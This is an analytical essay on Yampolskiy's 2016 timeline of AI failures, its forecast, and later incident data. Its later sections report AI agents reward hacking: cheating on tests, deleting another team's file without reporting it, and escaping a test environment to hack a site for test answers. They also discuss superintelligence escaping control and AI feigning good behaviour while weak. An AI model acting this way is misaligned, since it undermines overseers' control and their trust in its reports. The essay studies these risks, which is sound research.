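# Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's 2016 Timeline of AI Failures

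## The paper and how its list of failures was made

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity: a Timeline of AI Failures* is a short paper in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed sixteen failures of artificial intelligence (AI) from 1959 to 2016 and used them to forecast future ones. He posted it as a preprint on 25 October 2016. Yampolskiy expected failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable, and he thought that people might have no chance to recover from even one failure of a system far beyond human ability. Because the forecast starts from the list, its strength depends partly on which failures he included and which he left out.

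In 2016 Yampolskiy taught at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, where he had founded the Cybersecurity Lab in 2008. His doctoral thesis was on intrusion detection, including ways to recognise computer users by their behaviour. By 2012 he was also writing about how to confine a dangerous AI, and in 2015 he published the book *Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper joins these two lines of work. In it he calls AI safety research "at least partially, an adversarial field similar to cryptography or security". His funders included Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, as well as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Effective Altruism Ventures.

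Every entry on the list concerns *narrow AI*, which Yampolskiy distinguishes from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and *superintelligence*. Narrow AI works in one domain and needs substantial redesign to work in another. For example, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, cannot sort mail, and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, cannot drive a car. An AGI could switch domains, much as an average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter. Yampolskiy does not formally define superintelligence, but he uses the word for a system far more capable than the most capable humans. He remarks in passing that people with an IQ beyond 250 would be superintelligent by present standards.

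### The second author

The title page lists Yampolskiy and a co-author, M. S. Spellchecker, with Microsoft's head-office address and the email msspell@microsoft.com. The name is almost certainly a joke about the spelling checker in Microsoft's software. The acknowledgements mention only one author ("the author"), who thanks his funders and thanks Yana Feygin and Søren Elverlin for proofreading a draft. The text later appeared in a journal as *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), with Yampolskiy as the author and Spellchecker no longer listed.

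Yampolskiy seems never to have explained the joke directly. The closest thing to an explanation is a spoof paper, *When Should Co-Authorship Be Given to AI?*, which is undated but no older than October 2019. Its four listed authors are "G. P. Transformer, Jr." (OpenAI's text generator GPT-2), "End X. Note" (the reference manager EndNote), Spellchecker again, and Yampolskiy. GPT-2 wrote most of the text, and much of it is nonsense. Yampolskiy takes credit for the idea and the initial framework, and Spellchecker gets credit for proofreading. The introduction is about whether an AI that contributes significantly to a paper should be a co-author, "as has been done in some cases", and the only case cited at that point is the 2016 timeline. Later examples are a cat and a dog that scientists had listed as authors. The acknowledgements describe the paper as a "honeypot" for researchers who cite papers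 without reading them, so it is poor evidence for anything serious. It does support the obvious reading that Spellchecker is spell-checking software, which would make Yampolskiy the timeline's only human author.

### What counted as a failure

Yampolskiy begins by separating AI failures from accidents that merely involve a computer or a robot. He notes that software and industrial machines have hurt people since their early days, but that those accidents did not result from any intelligence in the machine. By his definition, AI failures come from "mistakes produced by the intelligence such systems are designed to exhibit". A photo-sorting program that mislabels a person has failed in this sense, because labeling is what it was built to do, but one that crashes because the disk is full has not.

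He then divides the mistakes by when they arise. In the *learning phase*, a system can learn something other than what its designers intended if the two occurred together in training. His example is an image classifier that was meant to recognise tanks but learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the photographs instead. (This is an old story that nobody seems to have traced to a documented experiment, and it may be folklore.) Related mistakes come from how a system is rewarded. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn points. The cyclist earned points for moving towards a target, and it learned to ride in circles because part of each lap took it towards the target. Yampolskiy also mentions a game-playing program that paused the game to avoid losing, and a football-playing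 program that touched the ball repeatedly to earn credit for possession.

The *performance phase* begins once the system is in use. Yampolskiy says much less about this phase. He writes that a number of causes can lead to failure and refers to earlier work, but gives no worked example. The distinction between phases is sensible, but he doesn't use it to sort the entries in the timeline.

Each entry on the list must be a failure of the intended intelligence, must be the first of its kind, and must not have been caused by hacking or any other intentional act. Because the list includes only first occurrences, it counts new kinds of failure, and its length is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail. Someone also has to decide when two failures are of the same kind. A recidivism program that disadvantages black defendants and a photo program that insults black users could count as one kind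 of failure (bias) or as two. Yampolskiy counts them as two and gives no criterion for telling kinds apart.

He collected the examples informally, and in the acknowledgements he thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying them. He describes no set procedure for which archives to search or what terms to use. He also used no severity scale and had no second coder check whether each case met the rules. This is not unusual for an exploratory paper, but a list gathered through social media in 2016 will lean towards what people were sharing then. Ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 or 2016, and none falls between 1983 and 2010.

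Yampolskiy knew that the boundary was loose. In *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (Mind Matters, 2020), an expanded version of the text, he writes that the list "could grow almost infinitely", depending on what one includes. He adds that, on the most extreme reading, any program with an "if statement" is narrow AI and all its bugs are AI failures. That reading would erase the distinction his definition depends on.

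### The sixteen entries

Yampolskiy describes most of the systems without naming them. The table adds the names and otherwise follows his account closely, including its errors.

| Year | System | What happened, according to the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program | Failed to solve real-world problems |
| 1982 | Eurisko, a program for making discoveries | Discovered how to cheat instead |
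| 1983 | Soviet early-warning system | Reported a nuclear attack that was not taking place |
| 2010 | Stock-trading software | Caused a trillion-dollar "flash crash", a sudden plunge in share prices |
| 2011 | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | Told "call me an ambulance", began to call the user Ambulance |
| 2013 | Object-recognition neural networks | Saw phantom objects in images of noise |
| 2015 | Google's automated email replies | Produced inappropriate responses |
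| 2015 | Robot at a Volkswagen plant | Grabbed and killed a man |
| 2015 | Google Photos | Labelled black people as gorillas |
| 2015 | Content filter of YouTube Kids | Failed to remove inappropriate content |
| 2016 | Northpointe's software for predicting reoffending | Acted in a racist way |
| 2016 | Computer-controlled ships in the game *Elite Dangerous* | Designed unauthorised superweapons |
| 2016 | Knightscope patrol robot | Collided with a child |
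| 2016 | AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program | Lost a game |
| 2016 | Tesla car on Autopilot | Had a fatal crash |
| 2016 | Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | Became verbally abusive |

Several of these entries fit the definition fairly easily. In one, an assistant designed to understand language misunderstood it. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) identifies the assistant as Siri. The Tesla crash probably fits too. According to TechRepublic's *Top 10 AI failures of 2016* (2016), which drew partly on Yampolskiy's list, Joshua Brown had Autopilot engaged when his car hit a tractor-trailer on a Florida highway, the first reported death with the feature in use. Musk later claimed that an upgrade to the Autopilot software would have prevented the collision. If so, the older software had fallen short at the driving task.

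Northpointe's program is also a fair entry, though Yampolskiy's phrase "acted racist" is imprecise. Black offenders were more likely than others to receive a high-risk rating, and according to TechRepublic, the news organisation ProPublica also found that the software predicted poorly regardless of race. Both are faults in the predictions the program was built to make. The patrol robot is harder to judge. It ran into a 16-month-old boy at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in July 2016, and its maker, Knightscope, called this a "freakish accident". Whether the entry meets the definition depends on why the robot failed to avoid him, which neither the list entry nor Knightscope's phrase explains.

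### Entries that break the rules

The death at Volkswagen is the clearest breach. On 29 June 2015 a contractor was helping to set up a stationary robot at the company's plant in Baunatal, Germany, when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany* reported that a company spokesman, citing initial findings, blamed human error and not a problem with the robot. Volkswagen had an interest in that conclusion, and three US workplace-safety officials wrote in CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* that it was unclear whether engineering error or human error was the cause. Neither would make the death an AI failure. The officials also noted that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings, and that factories protect workers mainly by keeping them at a distance. Coders at the AI Incident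 Database, a public collection of AI incidents that opened in 2020, wrote that there was "no AI linked to the robot".

By Yampolskiy's account, the 2015 death doesn't belong on the list for two reasons. Before the list begins, he distinguishes accidents with industrial robots from AI failures. He also notes that deadly robot accidents date back to the early days of the technology, so a death in 2015 could not be a first occurrence.

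The story told about the superweapons in *Elite Dangerous*, a space-combat game from the British company Frontier, is wrong. After an update in 2016, computer-controlled ships began destroying players with guns that should have been impossible. Mark Allen, the programmer who fixed the problem, explained it on the company's forum in the thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon's behaviour is set by a block of 40 to 50 values, such as range and rate of fire, which the game finds through a pointer, a stored memory address. The update let players modify their weapons, so Allen rewrote the pointers to allow for modified blocks as well as standard ones.

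The bug occurred when control of a computer-controlled ship passed from one player's machine to another's. A certain sequence of events during the handover, combined with some performance shortcuts and Allen's misunderstanding of a networking function, could leave a weapon's pointer aimed at a different weapon's block. A railgun would then take its firing pattern from a "slugshot" and order twelve shots. Another part of the program still treated it as a railgun, so it would fire twelve railgun rounds. The game's internal checks didn't catch the error because the wrong block was still valid. Only computer-controlled ships had the strange guns, because players' own ships never change machines in this way. The software that flies the ships did not choose, learn or design anything in this process.

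Frontier's own progress report on the bug, *News NPC AI update*, may have helped spread the myth that the AI had invented the guns. The company wrote that a networking issue had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities" (an NPC is a non-player character, controlled by the computer), and joked that it did not think the AI had become sentient. A hurried reader could misread the quoted phrase that way, and TechRepublic and Yampolskiy both told the story in roughly that form. Yampolskiy kept this entry and the Volkswagen death in the 2020 Mind Matters version, although he states there that "bugs in code or mistakes in design" do not qualify.

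Tay raises a different problem, because it satisfies one rule and breaks another. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016 to win over younger customers. Users fed it racist, sexist and homophobic material, and it began to produce the same. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised that Friday for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

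If Microsoft was right, Tay doesn't belong on the list, because Yampolskiy's rule excludes failures caused by hacking "or other intentional causes". Yampolskiy later described the episode in much the same way, writing in *What Will Happen When Your Company’s Algorithms Go Wrong?* that internet trolls "exploited vulnerabilities in the bot's code". The users who baited Tay acted on purpose, even if they didn't break into anything. One could defend the entry by saying that they only talked to the chatbot, as users were meant to, and that a bot that turns abusive after a day of abusive conversation has made something very like a learning-phase mistake. That is a good argument for a narrower rule, one that excludes break-ins but keeps manipulation through ordinary use.

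The source for the 2013 entry does not match the entry's description. Yampolskiy cites *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who took photographs that a network classified correctly and changed them by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the network misclassified them. The entry instead describes networks confidently identifying objects in images that look like static to a person. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images like that at the end of 2014. Either result is a real failure of the intelligence the network was built to show. But in both cases researchers constructed the images to fool the network, so a strict reader would have to drop the entry for the same reason as Tay.

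In March 2016 AlphaGo lost the fourth of five games to Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, but won the series. An expert quoted by TechRepublic thought Lee had found a weakness in Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo uses to judge its next move by sampling ways the game could continue. No entry on the list is a clearer failure of the intelligence a system was designed to have. But the loss is hard to see as a first occurrence, since Go programs had always lost to people, unless the words "world champion-level" in Yampolskiy's entry make it a new kind of failure. It also hurt nobody, yet it takes up as much room on the timeline as the Tesla crash because the timeline has no scale of severity. The 1959 entry is odder still, because it records no event. The General Problem Solver could handle well-defined puzzles but never extended to the general problems its name implied. That was a disappointment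 in a research programme, and it would be hard to date to any one year.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 may not have involved any AI. On 26 September of that year, the satellite warning system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds registered on the satellites' sensors as the flare of a rocket. Someone who counts all automatic detection as intelligence can call this a grave performance-phase mistake, but most people would call it a sensor error. Yampolskiy's definition doesn't settle the question, because it depends on whether a system's intelligence was at fault but includes no test for whether the system had any.

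The footnote for the 2010 flash crash links to a Gawker article about software that predicts reoffending. The paper uses the same link for its 2016 entry on Northpointe. It therefore gives no source for its claim that AI trading software caused the crash.

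## From the list to a forecast of more and worse failures

Yampolskiy bases three general claims on these sixteen entries. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that the timeline "has an exponential trend", that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", and that failures "will increase in frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability". These claims need different evidence. The first describes the past. The second concerns any single system, given enough time. The third is a forecast about all AI systems together, and it could turn out true even if the list were worthless.

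### The exponential trend

The list has one entry from the 1950s, two from the 1980s and thirteen from 2010 onwards. Four of those thirteen are from 2015 and six are from 2016, although Yampolskiy posted the paper that October.

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals. The running total on the timeline went from one to two in 23 years, from two to four in 28 years, from four to eight in five years, and from eight to sixteen in about one year. The curve is nearly flat for half a century and then rises steeply, so the growth isn't exponential. Yampolskiy doesn't fit a curve or report a statistical test, and with three entries before 2010 there would be little data to fit.

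A bend like that could come from a real surge in AI failures, but it could also come from people remembering recent failures better than old ones. All ten entries for 2015 and 2016 link to a news story or company blog post published around the time of the event, while two of the three entries before 2010 link to Wikipedia. A failure from 1975 had to be remembered for forty years to reach the list, but one from July 2016 needed only a single article. Companies also had far more AI products in use by 2016, and journalists were paying more attention to them.

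The rule about first occurrences should have the opposite effect, reducing the number of recent entries, because a repeat of an old kind of failure doesn't count. But new products bring new kinds of failure almost automatically. A photo-tagging service can't give someone an insulting label until a company releases it, so the count partly follows the number of new products, however reliable they are. Yampolskiy also remarks, just after the list, that spam filters, satellite navigation, machine translation and autocorrect go wrong so often that "it is harder to find examples of AIs that don't fail". If he is right, the list has sixteen entries mostly because he stopped collecting there.

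The list is even weaker as evidence about severity. It has no severity scores, so whether failures have become worse depends on the measure used. The worst years by deaths are 2015 and 2016, with one each if the Volkswagen death counts. The worst entry by money lost is the flash crash of 2010. The worst by potential harm is the false nuclear alarm of 1983, which could have been far more destructive than any later entry.

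### "An AI designed to do X"

The sentence about X has no time limit, so no observation could count against it. A program that has worked for ten years, or a hundred, may still fail the year after. Yampolskiy concedes that the sentence "may seem trivial", but he considers it a powerful tool for predicting failures.

The sentence rules out very little. Suppose a system fails at random once in 10,000 uses on average. The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is about 63% after 10,000 uses and more than 99% after 50,000. Any fixed error rate above zero makes failure almost certain given enough uses, so the sentence applies equally to a system that fails every day and one that fails once a century. But failure isn't guaranteed if the error rate keeps falling. If engineers keep improving a system so that its chance of failing is 10% in the first year and halves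 every year after that, it has about an 81% chance of never failing.

Yampolskiy derives eight predictions from the sentence, and most are close to certain. Joke-writing software will sometimes be unfunny, sarcasm detectors will mistake sincere remarks for sarcastic ones, and software that describes videos will misunderstand plots. The prediction that computer-generated worlds "may not be compelling" cannot be wrong. Three others are more interesting because they specify how the system will fail.

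He predicted that employee-screening software would "be systematically biased and thus hire low performers". Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating job applicants. The program had learned from a decade of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down those containing the word "women's". Amazon had noticed the bias by 2015, so the failure came before the prediction, though it wasn't yet public. Whether the program would have led Amazon to hire low performers is harder to judge, since Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

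He also predicted that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways that a real doctor would not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, provides indirect support for this. It describes KaBLE, a test of whether language models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Newer models scored 95% when the question attributed a false belief to a third person, but only 62.6% when the user stated the false belief as their own. Stanford HAI warns that such a model could reinforce a patient's mistaken belief and so contribute to a wrong diagnosis. Few doctors would be misled by that change of wording, but the test involved no diagnoses.

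The last of the three predictions was that a Mars explorer would misjudge its environment and fall into a crater. The nearest match is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which broke its rotor blades in a hard landing in January 2024. NASA's investigators thought the most likely cause was that its navigation system had too few visible features to follow over smooth sand, which would count as misjudging the environment, though the helicopter did not fall into a crater.

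These are respectable guesses, but the sentence about X contributed little to them. It implies that screening software will sometimes pick the wrong person. Yampolskiy knew from other sources, including his own entry on software that predicts reoffending, that the errors would be biased.

### Incident counts since 2016

The AI Incident Database offers much better data than the list for checking the forecast of more failures. It collects news reports of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It includes repeats and deliberate misuse, so its totals are not a continuation of Yampolskiy's list. According to Stanford HAI, the database's yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022. It then reached 149 in 2023 (*The Watchtower Imperative*, 2026), 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The last two increases are 56% and 55%, which looks much more like exponential growth than anything on the 2016 timeline.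 However, this covers only three yearly figures, and past totals change because the editors keep adding older cases.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a second monitor, which uses software to gather incidents from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. Stanford HAI notes that both sources show a sharp rise.

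They are not independent evidence, because both depend on press coverage. Booth reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. Atherton also thinks that the reported cases are a fraction of the real harm. Both can be true. A trend can still be measured from an undercount if the share of unreported cases stays the same, but closer scrutiny probably changes that share.

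The OECD's software groups articles into incidents within a four-day window, but newspapers often return to a story weeks or months later. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a single incident can therefore end up as several entries. Heavier coverage of the same events would push the monthly figure up.

One measure that doesn't rely on journalists is a survey of business leaders by Stanford's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but those affected tended to have more of them in 2025. The share of that group with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey had no respondents in China.

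None of these figures shows how often AI fails per use, because nobody has a good count of the uses. The same rise in yearly incidents could accompany either a rise or a fall in that rate. If incidents rise by 55% in a year while use doubles, incidents per use fall by about 22%. If use grows by only 20%, incidents per use rise by about 29%.

Self-driving cars are one of the few kinds of AI whose use is counted, because California makes companies report their test cars' mileage and every collision. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, combined those records with the AI Incident Database. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the test cars drove 23.4 million miles and the database recorded 39 incidents with self-driving cars. The monthly number of incidents was flat, and the number per million miles drifted downwards. Abraham and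 colleagues take this to suggest that the incidents are due to growing deployment rather than growing risk. That conclusion is a little strong, because the decline had a p-value of 0.274, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least that large about 27% of the time. The mileage also covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. The data therefore don't establish that the cars became either safer or more dangerous per mile.

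Their comparison with the official collision reports casts more doubt on press-based counts in general. The database showed between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions, and the two series barely moved together (a correlation of 0.12 out of a possible 1). The news-based count for cars also can't settle the trend on its own, because the result depends on the method. For 2014 to 2025, a straight-line fit showed no significant change, while a model designed for small counts showed a significant rise of about 44% every three years.

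### Which failures grew

Much of the growth is in deliberate misuse, which Yampolskiy kept off his list. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, classified by a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The largest group, malicious actors, has 567 incidents, and the group for safety problems, failures and limitations of the AI itself has 314. According to Booth, reports of malicious use grew eightfold after 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025.

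The MIT AI Risk Repository, which runs the project, found that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that people caused on purpose rose. A language model classified the incidents, and the researchers treat the patterns as indicative only. The number of capability and robustness failures may also still have grown, because the total number of incidents did. But the failures that most resemble Yampolskiy's entries, where a system is bad at its job, are not driving the increase.

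This weakens the list more than the forecast. Yampolskiy predicted that both AI failures and "premeditated Malevolent AI incidents" would increase, so the wave of scams and deepfakes (fake video or audio of real people) supports his forecast. But the list's sixteen cases gave him no basis for predicting more malicious incidents, because they were chosen to exclude malice.

Deepfakes also provide the best evidence that incidents have increased, not just press attention to them. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025. They used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate use, and Google searches to measure public attention. After adjusting for both, they found that incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. GitHub popularity is a rough proxy, since most scam victims will never know what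 software made the video. Incidents also rose once and then leveled off, whereas Yampolskiy expected a steady climb.

### Are the failures getting worse?

Evidence on severity is thin. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident for several types of harm. Over seven years, the ratings worsened for one type, toxic and malicious content, with fewer incidents rated negligible each year. The repository also found that the share of incidents in the "unacceptable" tier of the European Union's AI Act has grown every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. But that tier is a legal category for uses of AI, and an incident can fall into it without doing much damage.

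For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues weighted each incident by severity and found a slight upward trend that was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.078). The ratings are a doubtful measure of physical harm. They came from a field about national security, and none of the 75 incidents received the top rating, even though the set included the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

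People have trouble agreeing on severity even when they read the same reports. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a small pilot, but if trained reviewers with written instructions agree this little, a modest trend in severity could easily come from how raters score incidents. The forecast of worse failures may be right, but nobody has yet measured severity well enough to tell.

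### Capability and cheating

Yampolskiy's forecast links failures to capability, so the most direct test would compare weaker and stronger systems on the same tasks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary work. This problem is now usually called reward hacking, and the simulated cyclist that rode in circles for points was an early example.

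*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of twenty models, each of which faces 25 scenarios five times. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

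If cheating rose in proportion to capability, the newest flagship models should not be near the bottom of the ranking. But a comparison across developers can't isolate the effect of capability, because companies use different training data and methods and put different amounts of effort into discouraging cheating. If capability does make cheating more likely, but the companies with the strongest models also work hardest to suppress it, the ranking could look just as it does. Comparing the two Google models removes some of these differences, but Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and the training may also have changed between releases.

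Successive models from one company make a fairer comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where models search for a hidden piece of text and must stay within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs respectively, in 475 runs of each. Differences that small could easily be chance. The institute regards the rates as lower bounds because the AI model it used to detect cheating can miss cases.

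According to CyberScoop, the propensity to cheat was unrelated to capability. The institute itself, quoted in The Decoder, is more careful. It says training techniques substantially shape the behaviour, "and not just raw capability", which leaves capability some role. Either way, at least this type of failure doesn't seem to become more frequent in proportion to capability.

Severity could still rise with capability, because a stronger agent can do more damage when it cheats. In July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A weaker system with the same tendency to cheat would probably not have escaped. One case doesn't establish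 a trend, but it shows why Yampolskiy should have forecast frequency and severity separately, because better training could make cheating rarer while greater capability makes the worst instances more harmful.

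## Why the paper says a superintelligence must never fail

More frequent and more serious failures would still be tolerable if people could recover from each one. Yampolskiy thinks they can recover from the failures of narrow AI, but that a superintelligence might leave nobody to do the recovering. His argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* has four steps:

1. Every security system eventually fails.
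2. When an ordinary security system or a narrow AI fails, somebody loses money, privacy or perhaps their life, but people can fix the fault and try again.
3. When a superintelligence escapes control, everyone may die, so nobody gets to try again.
4. Cybersecurity experts can therefore aim to reduce the number of successful attacks, but AI safety researchers must make sure that none succeeds. Since every security system eventually fails, they can't.

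Yampolskiy admits in a footnote that long-term AI safety "can't succeed, but also doesn't have the luxury of ...".

### "Just wait longer"

Yampolskiy calls the first step the *Fundamental Theorem of Security* and adds: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." Theorems normally have proofs, but he offers only a long list of picked locks, escapes from supermax prisons, and forgeries that fooled experts. He overstates the record when he writes that every attempt at security in thousands of years of history has eventually failed. Plenty of locks are scrapped without ever being picked, but nobody records their histories. Like his sentence about an AI designed to do X, the theorem sets no deadline for failure, so no success can count against it.

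The theorem's importance depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant 1% yearly risk gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 years. If the risk starts at 1% and engineers halve it every year, the chance that the system ever fails can't exceed 2%, the sum of all the yearly risks.

If *p*ₖ is the chance of failure in year *k* for a system that has survived until then, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… As long as no single year makes failure certain, this product is above zero exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum. If the risk falls too slowly, the system is still sure to fail eventually. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, even though the chance of failure is only about 5% in the first century and 13% in the first million years.

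In a case like that, the theorem is true but hardly matters. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites the view of Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if an accident would take longer to happen than the system will be in use. Williams and Yampolskiy also explain that risk can rise because a good safety record makes people complacent and staff gradually drift away from written procedures. If a 1% annual risk doubles every year, a failure by the end of the sixth year is more likely than not.

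The list of sixteen failures doesn't show which of these patterns a superintelligence would follow, because it contains no failure rates from which to work out a trend. On the podcast The Great Simplification in 2026, Yampolskiy said that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the AI becomes and whoever tries to hack it. He thinks this is as impossible as perpetual motion. But physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would break well-tested laws of thermodynamics, and nobody has found a comparable law that stops a risk from falling quickly.

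Even the rapidly falling risk would be frightening if failure meant extinction. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 160 million lives. The arithmetic of falling risk undermines Yampolskiy's claim that failure is certain, but someone could accept it and still refuse to build the system.

### The Safe Human Problem

Yampolskiy also argues from human behaviour. His *Safe Human Problem* is how to guarantee that a particular person is safe. He compares it to AGI safety because both involve an agent with at least human intelligence that can affect the world. Societies have tried law, education, religion, punishment, love and even eugenics, and people still kill, steal and lie, "usually in proportion to how much they can get away with".

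Yampolskiy uses this record to argue against *value learning*, the proposal that an AI should learn what people value and act accordingly. People already have human values and are far from safe, he argues, so an AI with the same values might not be safe either. Similarly, he wouldn't trust people with artificially enhanced intelligence to check that an AGI is safe, because nobody would have verified that those people are safe.

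This is a good argument against a guarantee, but a weaker one against value learning as a whole. Human values include looking after oneself and one's family, and a lot of crime follows from that. Designers would want an AI to care about what happens to the people it serves, not to copy a thief's self-interest. They may not manage this, but a thief's conduct is poor evidence about a machine trained to have different motives.

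Yampolskiy doubts that good motives would last. Some people raised to serve God later drop that goal, and he suggests that a superintelligence might discard its "soft spot for humans" in the same way. But people who lose their faith have usually stopped believing that God exists, and an AI is unlikely to stop believing that humans exist.

Yampolskiy presents the comparison with humans as a *reduction*, a standard tool in computer science. Reducing problem A to problem B means showing that any solution to B would also solve A. He reduces AGI safety to the Safe Human Problem, so a way of making humans safe would also make AGI safe. This doesn't show that failure with humans means failure with AGI. He would need the reverse reduction for that, showing that any method for making AGI safe would also work on a person. That seems unlikely, because engineers can edit an AI's code, copy it and run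 the same test on it thousands of times. He leaves out the formal reduction as beyond the scope of the paper.

Yampolskiy gave a better version of the argument in 2026 on The Great Simplification. He said that societies cope with unsafe people because everyone has roughly the same intelligence and power, so a group can restrain an individual. That would no longer work with something "a million times smarter". The argument holds even if an AI is less selfish than a person, because it only assumes that the AI is too powerful for anyone to stop if its motives are bad.

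### Is safety all or nothing?

Yampolskiy writes that for an AGI safety system, "failure or success is a binary option". This is roughly right about extinction, which either happens or doesn't, but before anyone switches a system on, its chance of causing a catastrophe could be one in two or one in a million. He accepts this when he concludes that the best anyone can achieve is a "probabilistically safe system". In 2026 he said that AI companies' precautions, such as restricting a model's access to hardware, make it "safer, not safe" and gain time, which also suggests that safety comes in degrees.

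*Timeline of AI Failures* also moves too quickly from one failed safeguard to catastrophe. The abstract says a single failure "may" be catastrophic, but the demand for zero successful attacks assumes every breach would be. For a breach to kill everyone, the AI must get past all the other safeguards, have a goal that leads it to do harm, and be strong enough to win before people can respond.

Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. Yampolskiy's best reply is that a superintelligent attacker would look for a weakness that all three share, so far more than one attack in a thousand could get through. This is a strong reason to treat safety as an adversarial problem, but it doesn't show that every breach is fatal.

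The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past real safeguards, and people were still able to investigate afterwards. Yampolskiy would not see this as evidence against his argument, because those agents were not superintelligent. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he said that accidents with AI tools are usually limited in scope, but a superintelligent agent could destroy the planet by accident as easily as on purpose.

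### One decisive attempt

The best-known argument that humanity gets only one attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Soares compared AI companies to engineers who want to take off in a plane without landing gear and build the gear in flight, and who put their chance of success at 80%.

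Yudkowsky sets out the engineering argument in an essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Its engineers knew nobody could go and repair it, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact, so they could not send another update to correct the mistake.

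Yudkowsky expects the same difficulty with plans to correct a misbehaving superintelligence. He also doubts that people can solve the problem by learning from weaker AIs first. Any experiment that humanity can survive involves an AI that can't yet kill everyone, and an AI that reasons well will know this. It may behave well only because rebellion would fail. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The amount is part of what tempts people to steal, so the small loan doesn't show whether they would steal the billion.

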